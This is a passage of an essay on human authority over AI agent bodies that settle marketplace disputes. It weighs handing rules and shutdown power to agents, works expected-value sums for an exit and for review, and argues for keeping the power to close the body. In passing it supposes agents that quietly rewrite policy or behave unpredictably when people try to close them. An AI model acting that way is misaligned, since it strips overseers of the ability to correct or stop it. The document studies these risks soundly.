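Suppose the agents decide 99% of disputes correctly under the existing rules, and human reviewers would decide 95% correctly. With 35,000 disputes a week, the agents would make 350 mistakes and the reviewers 1,750, so the agents should probably decide. Now suppose the agents propose a new rule that buyers always win disputes under $20, because a hearing costs more than the sum at stake. Buyers would gain and sellers would lose. There is no correct answer to check this proposal against, so the agents' 99% score does not entitle them to adopt it. They may well be better than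 people at predicting how many sellers would leave, and people should take that forecast seriously, but somebody still has to choose between the buyers' interests and the sellers'.

The power to end the arrangement matters most when past accuracy is no longer a good guide. The company may replace the model, fraudsters may find a weakness, or sellers may come to prefer paying for human judges. If a good record allowed the body to refuse to close, people could not close it even after the record no longer applied.

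People must be able to shut a system down, but that does not mean they must approve everything it does. Shareholders, for example, can dismiss a board without approving the company's invoices.

### Answering the defenders of self-governing systems

The engineer Rahul Chandel's team ran a platform that delivered two million messages a second in 47 markets, but each new algorithm waited weeks for legal and compliance reviews. In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves* (Communications of the ACM), Chandel proposes "autonomic governance", in which software interprets and enforces policies, and adjusts how it does so, without waiting for people.

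Chandel is right that nobody can check two million messages a second, and that a program that blocks a forbidden message is more useful than a quarterly audit. But the weeks-long waits were for new algorithms, which arrive far less often than messages. The company could have hired more lawyers or sent them only the risky changes. When a critic objected that the proposal would let systems govern themselves, Chandel replied that people would set the rules, that high-stakes cases would go to a person, and that kill switches were essential. Chandel therefore wants machines to decide routine cases and people to keep the other two powers. The remaining danger is that software may interpret a policy so freely that it effectively changes the policy.

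*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues that rules written in advance cannot govern systems that make thousands of decisions faster than any committee can reconstruct them, and that a chief executive who sets the strategy for such a system has only nominal authority over what it does. It recommends continuous oversight while the system runs. The argument is a good objection to rules that try to foresee every case, but a weaker one to a fixed cap on the total fines per seller, because the cap applies whatever reason the agents find for the next fine.

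A bolder position, sometimes called handoverism, is that a wise and well-meaning AI should eventually take control of the rules as well. Parekh describes the essayist Scott Alexander's versions of this idea, which range from an AI that wins an election to one that arranges the world as it sees fit. The version that leaves people the most control gives each person an AI representative that votes as they would if they had thousands of hours to study each issue. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites an estimate by Teslo that 30% to 40% of people working on AI safety support a handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) opposes a handover but thinks that, apart from not building superintelligent AI at all, the suggested alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last.

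Even someone who expects the AI to govern better has a reason to keep the power to close an agent body. Suppose a company thinks the body has a 90% chance of being sound and saving it $3 million a year, and a 10% chance of being bad and costing it $20 million a year. Over ten years, an irrevocable handover has an expected value of 0.9 × $30 million − 0.1 × $200 million, or $7 million. If the company can close a bad body after one year, the loss in the bad case falls to $20 million and the expected value rises to $25 million. The power to close the body is therefore worth $18 million, minus the cost of maintaining it.

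A defender of handover could reply that people might close a sound body by mistake. In this example, the exit would stop being worthwhile only if people made that mistake about 74% of the time. But if the body has only a 1% chance of being bad, the exit is worth $1.8 million, and a 7% chance of a mistaken closure would cancel that out. The case for an exit therefore depends on how sure people can be that the body is sound and how well they would use the exit. It also assumes they would notice a bad body within a year.

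### When review pays for itself

Case-by-case review needs a separate calculation. It costs the marketplace $1.56 million a year. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a serious failure, and that review detects and prevents it with probability *d*. Review then pays for itself if

0.05 × *d* × (loss from the failure) > $1.56 million

Purely as an illustration, *d* can be set to the detection rates from Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, which were 13.6% for human testers and 89% for a classifier. The loss has to exceed about $229 million if *d* is 13.6%, and about $35 million if it is 89%.

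Both sums are large for this marketplace. Its disputes are worth $2.1 million a week, so agents that decided every dispute wrongly for a year would misdirect about $109 million. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of failures, the disputed money alone cannot justify their cost. To justify it, the company would have to fear something worse, such as a leak of every seller's customer data or a scandal that closed the marketplace.

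The result is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption | Loss at which review pays for itself |
|---|---|
| Reviewers prevent 13.6% of failures | $229 million |
| The same, but the yearly chance of failure is 1% | $1.15 billion |
| The failure affects 1% of rulings, so 450 audits have a 46% chance of revealing it | $68 million |
| Review prevents 89% of failures | $35 million |
| A classifier already prevents 89%, and reviewers add 0.57 percentage points | $5.5 billion |

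The last row counts only the six commands, out of the 1,053 in Anthropic's study, that testers stopped but the classifier would have allowed. If the marketplace's reviewers did no better, paying them to repeat a good AI screen's work would waste money. They should do what the screen can't, such as judging whether a rule is fair.

The calculation leaves out some benefits. Reviewers also correct ordinary mistakes. At 140 successful appeals a week worth $60 each, sellers and buyers recover about $437,000 a year, more than a quarter of the cost of review. The prospect of review may also make a failure less likely.

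It also leaves out the sound rulings that reviewers sometimes reject and the delay while they read. If reviewers act in time in only half of the cases they detect, the required loss doubles. Review could even raise the chance of failure by creating a false sense of security.

The formula also treats a 5% chance of losing $229 million as equal to a certain loss of about $11.5 million. A company that could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one should pay more to avoid the risk. But it might choose to pay less, because once it is bankrupt, the rest of the loss falls on sellers and their customers. The managers' break-even point may therefore be a poor guide to how much review the public needs. The formula also leaves out whether sellers accept the body's right to judge them.

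### Full, selective and last-resort authority

People can keep final authority while doing very different amounts of the work. The costs below are calculated at $100 an hour, and the last one includes 30 hours a week for the annual mandate review, drills and practice cases.

| Arrangement | What people decide | Yearly cost | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Every rule and ruling | $61 million | Decisions are few or irreversible, and people judge them at least as well as agents |
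| Selective | Reserved matters, important rules, appeals and audited cases | $2.3 million | Decisions are many, and people can tell which ones could do serious harm |
| Last-resort | The limits on the body, pauses, and whether it continues | $156,000 | Losses are small and reversible, programs can check the results, and users can easily leave |

Full authority over a large number of decisions tends to become authority in name only. With last-resort authority, people who never see ordinary cases may not recognise when the body has gone wrong, and 30 hours a week could be too little to keep them competent. Selective authority depends on choosing the right cases, which is hard when the harm comes from many small decisions.

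The marketplace could use different arrangements for different decisions: full authority for barring a person from trading, selective authority for fines, and last-resort authority for refunds when a file won't open. A hospital or a benefits office would need full authority over more of its decisions, because its users often can't go elsewhere and a wrong decision may do permanent damage.

### What could justify loosening control

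A low reversal rate is not enough to justify reducing human review, because reviewers may be rubber-stamping decisions. The company first has to test how well reviewers catch planted faults. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a useful standard: report the reliability, oversight burden and operating cost of a specific combination of people and AI, with statistical support, instead of certifying the agent by itself. Under this standard, a marketplace that wanted to halve its audits would have to test its people and AI together with half the audits.

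Audits can provide good evidence about common faults. If reviewers who recognise every serious fault examine 3,000 randomly chosen rulings and find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one ruling in 1,000 has one. At 100 audits a week, this takes 30 weeks. If they recognise only 60% of serious faults, it takes 50 weeks. But even reviewers who recognise every serious fault would need about 105,000 clean audits, or 20 years, to show with the same confidence that fewer than one ruling in 35,000 has one. The company can therefore use a clean record to reduce routine review, but not to remove a cap that protects against a rare disaster.

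The company could loosen control one step at a time and test each step with an experiment. For example, it could stop reviewing late-delivery disputes for a randomly chosen half of sellers for three months. It could then compare the two halves using a separate audit by people who don't know which half each case came from. If the unreviewed half has more serious errors, review should resume automatically. Any conclusion should lapse when the company changes the model, as the body's mandate does.

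People would need other evidence before relaxing their control over the rules. Outside experts could read a sample of the agents' proposals and report how many they would have rejected. Sellers and buyers should also have to agree, because even if the experts would have rejected none, the people who live under the rules might not want agents to write them. People should give up the power to end the arrangement last, if at all. A long, clean record might justify spending less on that power, as the 1% example suggests, but it can't show how the agents would behave if people tried to close the body.

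Recent evidence about the models gives little reason to relax that power now. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That risk may be low enough to let agents decide $60 disputes, but Anthropic has just raised its estimate and could raise it again.

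The company should also keep count of the steps it has taken, because each one can pass its own test while the share of decisions that people understand and can reverse keeps falling. Kulveit and colleagues expect human influence to disappear in this way. The outside members of the panel could set a minimum for that share in advance and refuse any further loosening of human authority that would take the share below it, even if the experiment went well.
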